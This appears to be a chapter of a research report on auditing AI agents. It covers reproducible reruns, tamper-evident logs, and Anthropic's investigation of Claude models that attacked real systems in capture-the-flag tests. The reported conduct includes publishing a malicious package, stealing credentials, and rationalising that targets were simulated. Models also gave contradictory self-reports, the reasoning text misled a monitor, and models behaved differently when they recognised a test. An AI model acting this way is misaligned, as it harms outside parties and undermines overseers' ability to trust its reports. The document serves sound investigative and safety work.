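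Even a complete record of tool results may not be enough for a full rerun, because if the model makes a call it didn't make the first time, the log has no result for it. Khatchadourian's experiments avoid this problem by using synthetic data and tools that can compute a result for any request. To do the same, a company would need a working copy of its databases as they stood on the day of the disputed run.

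*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) proposes similar requirements for training models. Developers would have to declare all the data, software and hardware they used, so that others could rebuild the model and check it. Where an exact match is impractical, they would state in advance how large a numerical difference is acceptable and how to test for it. Agreeing beforehand on what counts as a match would also help with agent audits, because it would keep the two parties from arguing about it after seeing the result.

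With a hosted model, an outside auditor lacks the first three items in the table and can't control the server's load. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI offers a seed setting and returns a "system fingerprint" to help customers track changes in its models, but promises only "mostly consistent" results. If the fingerprint has changed, the auditor knows that a rerun may not be comparable but can't restore the old system. Once the vendor retires the model, nobody else can run it. Playback still works because it needs only the recording. With an open-weight model, a company can keep its own copy of the weights and serving software.

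If rerunning a hosted model gives a different output from the one in the log, that is weak evidence for any particular cause. Someone may have altered the log, but an updated model, a busier server or ordinary sampling could also cause a mismatch. A long answer that matches word for word is more informative, because a substantially different model would be unlikely to produce it.

### One answer or a distribution of answers

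Thinking Machines Lab treats unrepeatable output as a bug that engineers should fix. If a model always gives the same output for the same input, a developer who changes one line of a prompt knows that any difference in the answer comes from that line. Gond and colleagues include safety audits among the tasks that need exact repetition. Hatta adds that nobody can audit a trillion-parameter model by reading it, so outsiders need a way to check that the declared inputs produce the declared outputs.

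Joshi and colleagues argue the opposite. They see a language model as a probability distribution over possible answers, so fixing one answer per prompt hides most of its behaviour. Suppose the refund agent has a 2% chance of paying a certain type of fraudulent claim and otherwise refuses. If the choice comes down to a single token, the agent will refuse in every rerun at temperature zero. But with ordinary sampling, a shop can expect the agent to pay about 200 of every 10,000 such claims. Joshi and colleagues report that deterministic tests systematically underestimated rare but dangerous outputs.

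They distinguish three goals that people often call determinism. Bitwise determinism means every run gives exactly the same output. Distributional reproducibility means individual answers may differ, but each type of answer keeps the same frequency. Semantic stability means the wording may change, but the meaning or outcome does not. For the refund agent, semantic stability might mean that it always refuses the fraudulent claim, however it words the refusal.

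Joshi and colleagues' objection is a convincing argument against judging a model by a single answer at temperature zero, but a much weaker one against batch-invariant kernels. With these kernels and a seed for each request, an investigator can draw a thousand different answers and reproduce every one. Rounding differences caused by a busy server aren't a useful part of the distribution, and Joshi and colleagues also want to separate such noise from the model's real uncertainty.

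A company that runs its own model can have both kinds of evidence if it uses deterministic kernels from the start and logs the seed. Rerunning the disputed step with the same seed should reproduce the answer exactly, and rerunning it with many different seeds shows how often the agent would have acted that way. If the agent pays in 600 of 1,000 runs, its policy or prompt is probably faulty, but if it pays in only two, the failure is rare and ordinary testing could easily have missed it. Even a failure that occurs in 2% of runs has a 13% chance of not appearing in 100 runs, and it takes about 300 runs to reduce that chance to 0.2%.

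## Finding out why an agent acted

An outside auditor can rarely run a hosted model under its original conditions, but the company that made the model can. The company also has the full reasoning text and tools for inspecting the network's internals. In September 2026, Anthropic used all of these to find out why its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests, and published the results as *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Although few investigators will ever have better records, Anthropic had to withdraw its first explanation, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant.

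All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. None of the prompts listed the systems in scope.

| Model | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. | The session timed out while the model was preparing another package. |
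| An internal research model | Lost its practice target, went looking for it on the internet and broke into an unrelated company's system. | The model recognised a real company and stopped. |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target and copied its users' data. | In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding. |
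| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Cut off its own target by accident, tried to give up, then broke into an outside machine. | The model used up its token budget. |

The runs took between about 10 and 34 hours each. The Mythos 5 run alone contains 1,881 actions.

### Finding the runs

Anthropic started searching on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment and entered another company's systems. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and had found three incidents by 24 July. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

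Anthropic had used an AI agent to search for the incidents so that it could disclose them quickly, but the agent missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found these transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. They contained the fourth incident, which happened in January.

The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, sub-agent logs and many tests unrelated to security. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which narrowed the set to 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

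The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that almost no other developer could run a search of this size, and that Anthropic still took until August to find an incident from January. One reason for the delay, described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), is that before July the company generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its test transcripts. The logs of the January run existed all along, but apparently nobody had looked at them closely enough to notice the attack.

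### Two explanations of the same transcripts

On 30 July, Anthropic said the models carried out the attacks because they believed the real systems they had found were part of an exercise. The prompt had told them that they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not act as its developers intend. Fortune (2026) reported as fact that the models held this belief.

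The evidence for this came from the models' reasoning text. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then argued that it was on a simulated internet, because the sites' security certificates, which were genuine, came from authorities it did not recognise, and because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026.

A month later Anthropic was less sure. It identified motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task as alignment problems, but left open whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that the systems were real. In September Anthropic dropped the July explanation, writing that it should have avoided strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now attributed the attacks to recklessness and what it called biased reasoning, in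 which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions.

The transcripts were the same in July and September. The July account had treated a statement in the reasoning text as the cause of the action that followed. But a model that believes it is in a simulation will write that it is, and so will a model that leans towards whatever conclusion lets it continue. An investigator can't tell the two apart from the text alone. The difference matters for the repair, because sealing off the test network would solve the problem with the first model but leave the second just as reckless the next time a safeguard fails.

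### Reading the reasoning text

Anthropic still relied mainly on reading the models' actions and the reasoning before each one. This is how it found the point where Mythos 5 correctly suspected that it was on the real internet, then dropped the idea. At action 81, the model noted that the repository's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet", but one action later it had decided that it was probably in a simulation. When security scanners later installed its package, the model took them for scripted actors.

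In only three passages of the Mythos 5 run did the model clearly treat a tool result as a sign of the real internet. Anthropic gives this as 1% of all actions, but three out of 1,881 would be 0.2%, so the percentage presumably refers to a smaller set. In 72% of cases, the model described the results in its reasoning as part of the simulation, and in 27% it didn't address the question. Anthropic then showed each tool result on its own to separate instances of the same model, which judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems.

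The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but the gap between 79% and 1% exaggerates its bias. The separate instances answered a direct question, whereas the model only sometimes had occasion to comment during the run. The run also began with a false statement that there was no internet access, which gave the model some reason to read ambiguous results as simulated. The comparison is fairer for the internal research model, which used roughly 50,000 tokens reasoning about this question. Its reasoning treated 31% of the evidence as real, while separate instances treated 66% as real.

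The false prompt is a weaker excuse for what Mythos 5 did next. Email providers asked for a phone number at sign-up, so the model looked for cryptocurrency to buy one, which Anthropic considers unlikely to be part of an exercise. The model never systematically tested whether the internet was real. In five places, it saw signs of a real network and noted that its next step would work whether or not the network was real, though none of those steps was harmful.

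The reasoning text also misled an automated monitor, a language model that Anthropic tested for reviewing transcripts after the fact. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the talk of a simulation led it to treat the activity as permitted. When researchers removed the reasoning and left the tool calls and results, it flagged about 50%. The search of 481 million transcripts therefore calls for some caution, since Claude reviewed them, although that search did find the Mythos 5 run again. Removing the reasoning from every transcript would not solve the problem, because the same monitor would probably have missed the internal research model's attack if that model had not written about the harm it was causing.

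### Asking the model at a paused point

An investigator can also cut a transcript off at a chosen step, insert a question from a human and let the model answer. Anthropic did this throughout the runs. The model generates a new answer from the old text, and that answer may not reflect what produced the original action.

Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package, it acknowledged in up to 88% of answers that its actions might affect real systems. By action 250, the share had fallen to about 15%. After the first compaction of its context, at about action 870, the share dropped to nearly zero and stayed there while the model published the package. After the second compaction, it jumped to about 40%. Anthropic takes the decline as a sign that the model's context biased its reading of the evidence. The changes after each compaction suggest that summarizing the context to save space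 can change what a model later says about its situation.

The wording of the question also affected the answers. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question, but in 27% when the question asked for a private note that the operators would not read. When it admitted possible harm, researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the admission and said its surroundings were certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. Anthropic points out that contradictory answers can't all be honest reports of what the model believed.

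Opus 4.7 reversed itself in the other direction. When asked whether it had authorisation to access the real company's system, it answered yes 75% of the time. Researchers then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, and every time the model conceded that the authorisation did not. The model may have known this all along, or it may never have considered the matter until asked. It may also have agreed because the second question hinted at the expected answer.

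A model can make such an admission without remembering the run. Anthropic gave the same transcripts to Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which had taken no part in the incidents, and asked whether the preceding reasoning was biased. They said yes in nearly all cases, while Mythos 5 said yes about its own transcript only about 23% of the time. The answers are useful for learning how a model judges a run, but they are poor evidence of why the agent acted as it did.

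### Inspecting internal activations

Anthropic used two tools to examine activations, the large sets of numbers a model computes as it processes text. A natural language autoencoder turns activations into a short description in plain English. The template lens, or T-lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation found before a particular word in a large body of text. Both might reveal doubts that the model did not write down.

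The signals were faint for Mythos 5. Where the model called its environment simulated, the T-lens showed raised activity for words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in matched text. The autoencoder descriptions presented the environment as real for 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where the model called it simulated in its reasoning. For example, when the model entered a test card number on what it called a simulated payment page, the description referred to a real one.

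The autoencoder can make things up, and Anthropic reports a control for the first figure but not for the second. The 19% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the autoencoder produces "this is real" when a model has no doubts.

The researchers also applied the autoencoder to 2,430 follow-up answers in which Mythos 5 had described its actions as harmless. For 103 of them (4%), the autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly mentioned rationalisation, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". But the model was writing an argument for continuing at the time, so the autoencoder may only have been describing that text. Anthropic treats these results as inconclusive on their own. They are consistent with the other evidence that the model's stated confidence was unjustified, but they wouldn't support an accusation that it had lied.

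### Resampling edited transcripts

The most informative experiments resampled the model from edited transcripts. Because each version starts from the same history, a large difference in behaviour is probably due to the edit. The method doesn't depend on the model's explanation of its own behaviour.

At action 67, just before Mythos 5 committed to the upload, researchers added technical details to the preceding tool result that made the network look more real. In 88% of runs, up from about 11%, the model then wrote that the target might be real. But it went outside its sandbox, the isolated test environment, in about 45% of runs with or without the added details. Evidence that the network was fake made no clear difference to its actions either.

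This is the strongest evidence against the July explanation. If the belief that everything was simulated had caused the attack, weakening that belief should have reduced the attacks.

The belief may still have mattered in the extreme case. When researchers added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. One interpretation is that the model avoided targets it was sure were real but continued as long as it had any doubt.

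Another experiment suggests that a message's position matters as well as its content. Researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The table shows how often Mythos 5 stopped, by the number of its own turns between the reminder and the action.

| Turns between the reminder and the action | Share of runs in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
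| One | 55% |
| Two | 45% |
| Three | 40% |
| No reminder given | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a momentum effect, in which the model's own recent activity outweighs the instruction. An investigator who finds a rule in the context therefore cannot tell from its presence alone how much it influenced the model. If the refund agent had received the refund policy 50 steps before breaking it, the log would correctly show that the policy was in the context. But the agent might have followed the policy if the harness had repeated it just before the payment.

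The experiments largely confirmed the reasoning Opus 4.7 had written down, which said that the company was real and that attacking it was part of the exercise. Adding a registration record for a long-established business made no real difference. The model accessed the company's system in 67% of runs with the record and 69% without it. A banner on the site forbidding access cut this to 23%, mostly harmless reading, and a note from the operator cut it to zero. The attack depended on whether the model believed it had permission. Yet when researchers reran key moments without such edits, its reasoning questioned ownership or authorisation only 1.5% of the time, so someone reading it would have had little reason to suspect how much permission mattered.

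Resampling has its own weaknesses. In longer continuations, another Claude model makes up the tool results, which may differ from what the real tools would return. The resampled model also starts from a history that contains its earlier misconduct, which may make it more likely to continue. Inserting text can itself change the outcome. In the experiments on the internal research model, adding a neutral sentence to its reasoning raised the rate at which it stopped from 5.5% to 14%.

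Anthropic says it trusts the reasoning text and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience with them, whereas Ren and colleagues rank an agent's own statements lowest. Anthropic used language models to classify most of the outputs and couldn't check them all by hand, so it is more confident in differences between conditions than in absolute rates, which favours resampling. The comparison of 11% with 88% should hold up even if the classifier is somewhat too strict or too lenient.

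### Why one decision to stop proves little

In July, the internal research model gave reason for hope because it had recognised that its target was a real company and ended its attack without being told to. Anthropic noted that the most recent of the three models had behaved best, which was consistent with newer models responding more appropriately, but it called for more testing.

The testing did not support this. When Anthropic reran the model from the moment of recognition, for up to ten further actions each time, the model backed off in only 5.5% of runs. The original outcome was rare, and a reader could not have known that from its log.

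A low rate over ten actions doesn't mean that the model would never have stopped. If every further block of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of ending the attack, the chance that it ended within 100 actions would be:

1 − 0.945¹⁰ ≈ 0.43

Within 500 actions, the probability would be about 94%. But the decisions may not be independent. A model that has just produced an argument that its targets are legitimate may repeat it at every step, and so could continue indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which description is more accurate.

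The model's decision to stop did depend on the evidence. When researchers replaced the real company's name with a fictional one, the model never backed off. When they inserted into its reasoning a statement that the situation was real, it always backed off. The model therefore had a weak tendency to spare real targets, which the original run made look reliable.

The experiments also found a more practical cause, which was that the model had no accepted way to quit. When new instructions let it end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, it gave up in every run within four turns of losing its target. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to abort its task, and tried seven more times later in the run, but a misconfigured harness prevented it. In both cases, the attack followed from an impossible task with no accepted way out, as well as from the model's recklessness. Auditors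 who looked only for a motive could easily overlook the task's role.

### Causes in training

Asking why an agent acted can also mean asking why the model had such tendencies at all, and only the model's maker has the relevant records. Anthropic searched its training runs for biased reasoning and found milder forms in about 2% to 3% of Mythos 5's training episodes. The rate did not increase as training went on, so training did not obviously reward such reasoning.

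In a rarer but seemingly more relevant pattern, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest actions in about 0.025% of the episodes by saying that the website or application was simulated. It was right about the simulation, because the training tasks used imitation websites. Anthropic suggests that its models may lean towards assuming a simulation when they are uncertain, because so much of their training takes place in one.

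Anthropic also reviewed its choice of which version of Mythos 5 to release. It had trained two, one with tasks designed to teach the model to accept failure and respect boundaries. Staff found the version without these tasks much more usable, and Anthropic released it, a decision it now considers a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with more such tasks averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a 1-to-10 scale where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic did not find a single root cause, and the experiment shows only that the training could have reduced the problem.

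### Re-runs that models recognise as tests

Resampling starts partway through a real history. To measure how often such behaviour occurs when the exercise is run from the beginning, Anthropic built simulated versions in which an automated auditor plays the internet and the other people. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Opus 5 did so in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

In every harmful run, the model treated at least part of the situation as fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs, and in the other 24% it accepted that the infrastructure was real but took the people for bots or actors. This time the models were right, because the runs were simulated. A simulation can reproduce a model's statement that "this is a simulation", but it can't reproduce the original mistake, because in the original incident that statement was false.

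The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had the same difficulty with a separate incident in July 2026. It had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions outside the exercise in nine of 43 runs.

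Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026*, built simulated replications of that test. Mythos 5 often wrote that the people it was targeting were simulated and gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They conclude that evaluators should count this behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model mentions a simulation. That seems right for Mythos 5, because its actions changed so little when researchers changed what it said about its surroundings.

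Newer models are harder to judge. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why these models behaved better in the replications. Better training could explain the improvement, but so could the models recognizing that they were being tested.

This awareness is now very common. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Considering this doesn't necessarily change what a model does, but there are signs that it sometimes does. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for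 three earlier models. However, cheema complains that Anthropic gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect on behaviour.

In an informal experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The results come from a single environment, and peralice calls them very tentative.

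If these results hold up, an investigator who reran a disputed task in an obvious test setting could measure only a fifth of the true failure rate. Fable 5.2 behaved better when told it was being tested, but the models in Anthropic's simulations did harm only after deciding that something was fake. A re-run that a model recognises as a test may therefore make it look safer or more dangerous than it was. Continuing from the recorded transcript reduces the problem because the model receives the same realistic history as the original agent, at least until invented tool results begin.

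### How much reasoning text still reveals

Macar and colleagues found that a stated motive could have little effect on an action, and the Mythos 5 experiments suggest the same. AISI tested for a different weakness, models' ability to do more of their thinking without writing it down. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) tracked several properties that let monitors catch misconduct and found many of them weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

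One test gives models mathematics problems and prevents them from writing out their working. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for earlier models. An agent that can do this could weigh a fairly complicated decision without leaving any trace in its reasoning text, so a short or empty passage before an action no longer suggests that the decision was simple.

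AISI also told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they still struggled to sustain it over tens of thousands of words. The Stack quotes the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as saying Astra has greater control over what appears in its reasoning. These tests measure what models can do on request. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI gives no figure for how often they do it in ordinary use.

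Training can make the problem worse. If developers reward or punish a model for what it writes in its reasoning, it may learn to write what they want to read while its behaviour stays the same. Anthropic tries to avoid this but found that several misconfigurations had caused a fraction of its runs to train on the reasoning text. It froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April 2026, partly to fix this.

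The reasoning text still has some value. Opus 4.7 wrote openly that it was dealing with a real company's users, and the internal research model's doubts are easy to follow. An admission of misconduct in reasoning text is usually worth taking seriously, but the absence of one is much weaker evidence that nothing was wrong.

### What outsiders receive

Customers of a hosted model often can't read its full reasoning text. Depending on the vendor and the settings, they may get a summary, an encrypted block, or only the tool calls and the final answer. Bolin shows that OpenAI's Codex receives both a summary and an encrypted block.

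A summary can keep the general line of argument but lose an important passage. For example, a summary of a run with 1,881 actions could easily omit Mythos 5's doubts at action 81. An encrypted block contains more than a summary, and the customer can send it back so that the model continues from its earlier reasoning, as long as the vendor still accepts the block. But the customer can't read it or edit a sentence to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

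The table compares what the different parties can do with the four methods.

| Method | The model's maker | A customer of a hosted model | A company running an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the reasoning text | Full text | Often a summary or nothing | Full text, if the harness saved it |
| Asking follow-up questions | Yes | Yes, while the vendor still offers the model | Yes |
| Inspecting activations | Yes | No | Yes, with suitable tools and staff |
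| Resampling edited transcripts | Yes, including edits to the reasoning | Only with edits to messages and tool results | Yes, including edits to the reasoning |

A shop using a hosted model could therefore test whether the suspicious sentence in a customer's ticket affected a disputed refund, even without access to the model's reasoning. But it might not learn why the sentence had an effect.

Professional evaluators sometimes get more access. For its assessment of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had access with visible reasoning for ten business days. Anthropic agreed to broader access for METR's independent investigation of the four incidents, including transcripts from outside the incident period and permission for employees to share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended. By early December 2026, METR did not appear to have published any findings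 from the investigation.

METR's staff also produced a separate October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It relied solely on a report written by Anthropic, which could veto publication but asked for no redactions. For now, the account of why the models attacked depends almost entirely on the company that built them. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check Anthropic's interpretation of the reasoning text. They would also need access to Mythos 5 to repeat the resampling, and its weights to check the activation evidence.

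## Proving that a record is intact, complete and from the stated model

A transcript like the one Anthropic published for Mythos 5 does not by itself show that it is unedited and complete, or that Mythos 5 wrote it. Cryptography is good at revealing edits, and there are several ways to prove which model produced a text, but missing steps are much harder to detect.

### Four properties of a record

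Integrity means nobody has changed the record since the harness wrote it. Completeness means the record leaves nothing out. Truth means the entries match what happened, and origin means the model named in the record produced the output. A log can have only some of these properties, as these cases from the refund agent show.

| Case | What holds | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| The agent runs a script that sends a second refund without going through the harness. Nobody touches the log afterwards. | Integrity | Completeness |
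| The payment tool returns "paid" although the bank rejected the transfer, and the harness logs a completed refund. | Integrity and completeness | Truth |
| A bug makes the harness log a $60 refund as $600. An employee later corrects the entry by hand. | Truth | Integrity |
| The vendor answers from a cheaper model than the one named in the log. The amount and recipient are right. | Truth about the payment | Origin |
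| The stated model tells the customer that it checked the refund policy, but it never opened the policy. | Origin | Truth of the message |

The employee's correction breaks the record's integrity just as a fraudulent edit would. Accountants avoid this problem by adding a correcting entry and leaving the old one in place, and an agent's log can work the same way.

### A hash chain worked out by hand

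Suppose the agent pays $600 for the $60 lamp, and the log has three entries. The hash of each entry covers the entry itself and the hash before it:

h_i = H(entry_i, h_(i−1))

Real systems typically use the function SHA-256, which is too laborious to calculate by hand. The toy function used here multiplies the number in the entry by 37 and the previous hash by 91, adds the results and keeps the last three digits. The first entry has no predecessor, so its previous hash is 0.

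| Entry | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent looks up order 173. | 37 × 173 + 91 × 0 = 6,401 | 401 |
| 2. The agent pays $600. | 37 × 600 + 91 × 401 = 58,691 | 691 |
| 3. The harness closes ticket 412. | 37 × 412 + 91 × 691 = 78,125 | 125 |

An employee who wants to hide the mistake changes $600 to $60. The second calculation now gives 38,711, so the hash should be 711, but the log still has 691. If the employee replaces 691 with 711, the third calculation gives 79,945, so its hash should be 945, but the log has 125. Once the employee replaces that hash too, every hash matches its calculation and the log shows a $60 payment.

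If the shop holds the only copy, nobody can detect the rewrite. To detect it, someone else must have kept the number 125 where the employee can't change it, but that person doesn't need the rest of the log.

The toy function gives a payment of $1,600 the same hash as one of $600, because the extra 37,000 doesn't affect the last three digits. SHA-256 doesn't have this weakness. It has about 10⁷⁷ possible results, compared with 1,000 for the toy function.

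### Merkle trees, signatures and anchors

A hash chain is awkward when an auditor needs only one entry out of 10,000, because connecting it to the latest hash means working through everything that came after it. A Merkle tree combines the hashes in pairs instead. For four entries with the hashes a, b, c and d:

left = H(a, b)

right = H(c, d)

root = H(left, right)

To prove that the third entry belongs to the log, the shop hands over the entry, hash d and the left hash. The auditor calculates hash c from the entry, then the right hash, then the root, and compares this root with the one the shop committed to earlier. The auditor never sees the other three entries, which may concern other customers. Doubling the length of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so 14 hashes are enough for 10,000 entries. A similar proof can show that yesterday's log is the beginning of today's.

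A signature on the root shows who committed to it. The shop has the key, so it could still rewrite the log and sign a new root. But an auditor who had already received the old root would then have two conflicting roots, both signed by the shop.

Anchoring gives everyone a dated copy of the root. If the shop had published the hash 125 on a blockchain at noon, a chain ending in 945 would not match it. However, anchoring would not detect any rewriting the employee did before noon. It also can't reveal an event that was never logged. If a script paid the $600 without going through the harness, the published hash would still match the incomplete log.

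### The Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines these techniques. The software intercepts each tool call and writes an entry with eight fields: the action the model proposed, the rules that checked it, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the sources the agent had used, the versions of the code, and any agent that delegated the task. It leaves out the reasoning text, partly because vendors may forbid customers to log it. An investigator would therefore have good evidence of what the agent did and who approved it, but little evidence of why the agent did it.

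The recorder links the entries in a hash chain and puts each batch of 100 into a Merkle tree. It then hashes the tree's root together with the previous batch's published hash and publishes the new 32-byte hash. Because each published hash depends on the one before it, an operator who deletes a batch leaves a visible gap. The contents stay off the blockchain, and the recorder can encrypt each entry with a separate key, so the shop can show an auditor three entries without revealing the rest.

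The threat model is an attacker who takes over the agent's computer and then edits, deletes or reorders old entries, or shows different histories to different people. Nothing the attacker writes after the takeover can be trusted, and the recorder protects earlier entries only once it has anchored them. Anchoring in smaller batches leaves entries exposed for less time but costs more. The table gives the cost of anchoring 100,000 entries.

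| Entries per batch | Exposed window at one entry per second | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a cheaper network built on Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured how much computation each anchor needed on a test network and converted it to dollars using assumed fees, so actual costs will vary with the market. Recording an entry typically took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes. Closing a batch took longer, at around 30 milliseconds, because the software had to prepare a blockchain transaction.

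They also tampered with a simulated log of 10,000 entries. The hash chain alone exposed nine out of ten edits. It missed the edit to the final entry because no later entry contained that entry's hash. Adding the Merkle tree exposed that edit too. Only anchoring exposed a fork, a second, internally consistent version of the log. The full system caught every attack without a false alarm, but this mostly confirms that the software applies the mathematics correctly. An attacker who takes over can still delete the newest entries undetected unless another computer has a copy.

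The design is explicitly not meant to guarantee a complete record. An agent that finds a way around the recorder leaves no entry, and an operator can suppress an event within a batch before the recorder hashes it. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the tool-call gateway on trusted hardware so that outsiders could check that the operator had not modified it. They have not built this, and an agent with another route to the internet could still bypass the gateway.

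### Right to History

Zhang (2026) makes the much stronger claim in *Right to History* that people are entitled to a complete and verifiable record of every action an AI agent takes on their own hardware, and presents a program called PunkGo to provide one. Agents submit their actions to PunkGo, which checks whether the agent has permission, deducts the action from a budget, adds an entry to a Merkle tree and returns a receipt. An action typically took 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds, and PunkGo handled about 400 per second, which is plenty for a personal agent. Generating a proof for a log of 10,000 entries took 19 milliseconds, but a test with 100,000 entries was impractical.

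PunkGo's completeness rule covers only actions that pass the permission check and fit the budget. To test the rule, Zhang submitted 15 permitted actions and five aimed at forbidden system targets. PunkGo passed because the log contained the 15 and omitted the five. But if someone had hijacked the agent, an investigator would want to see those five attempts. Zhang argues that the budget discourages repeated probing. In the procedure as described, however, PunkGo rejects a forbidden action before deducting anything from the budget, so it's not clear that probing uses any of it. Recording the rejections would be a simple fix, which Zhang mentions as an option.

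A more serious gap is that PunkGo doesn't carry out the actions it records. The agent runs a command itself and then reports the result. PunkGo checks the format of the report but not whether the command ran or the files exist. It also doesn't confine the agent, so an agent that reports nothing leaves no trace. Zhang's threat model treats the agent as untrusted, yet whether the log is complete and true depends on what the agent reports. Zhang acknowledges that the entries are claims and compares PunkGo to the public logs of website certificates, which record what an issuer claimed without checking it. That is a reasonable defence of the log as evidence of who claimed what, but it doesn't support calling the log a record of every action.

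The threat model also excludes anyone with full administrator rights, who could stop PunkGo, edit its database and rebuild the tree. On a personal computer, that person is usually the owner. PunkGo may protect the owner from an agent that tries to alter the log, but a bank in a dispute with the owner would have little reason to trust the owner's copy. PunkGo can already export signed roots, so a natural next step would be to publish them somewhere else.

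A complete record is easier to achieve when an agent has only one way to act. If the recorder holds the only password for the payment company and writes an entry before sending each request, the agent can't make a payment without leaving a record. This works for an agent that issues refunds through the recorder, but not for one that can write and run arbitrary programs with its own network access.

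### Blockchains, independent logs and receipts

An operator can store the outside copy of a hash in several places, which Bindschaedler and colleagues compare by whom an investigator has to trust in each case.

| Outside record | Whom an investigator has to trust |
|---|---|
| Signed digest, such as the signed hash files that Amazon provides for its cloud logs | Whoever holds the signing key |
| Transparency log, a public list to which its operator should only add | The log's operator |
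| Timestamping authority, which signs a hash together with the time | The authority |
| Public blockchain | The network as a whole, which has to stay available and keep its history |

They consider hash chains on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. If two companies have already agreed on an auditor, a transparency log or a timestamp may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain. They think a public blockchain is worthwhile when the parties have not agreed on a neutral third party. They base this on reasoning about trust and did not test the alternatives against each other.

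The advantage of a blockchain is also smaller than it first appears, because an investigator still has to know which blockchain account belongs to the recorder. Otherwise, an operator could anchor two versions of a log from two accounts and later present the more convenient one. The operator therefore has to announce its account in advance. A shop and its payment company could instead name a timestamping service in their contract, which would hardly be more work. Blockchains make more sense for agents whose owners have never met and have no contract.

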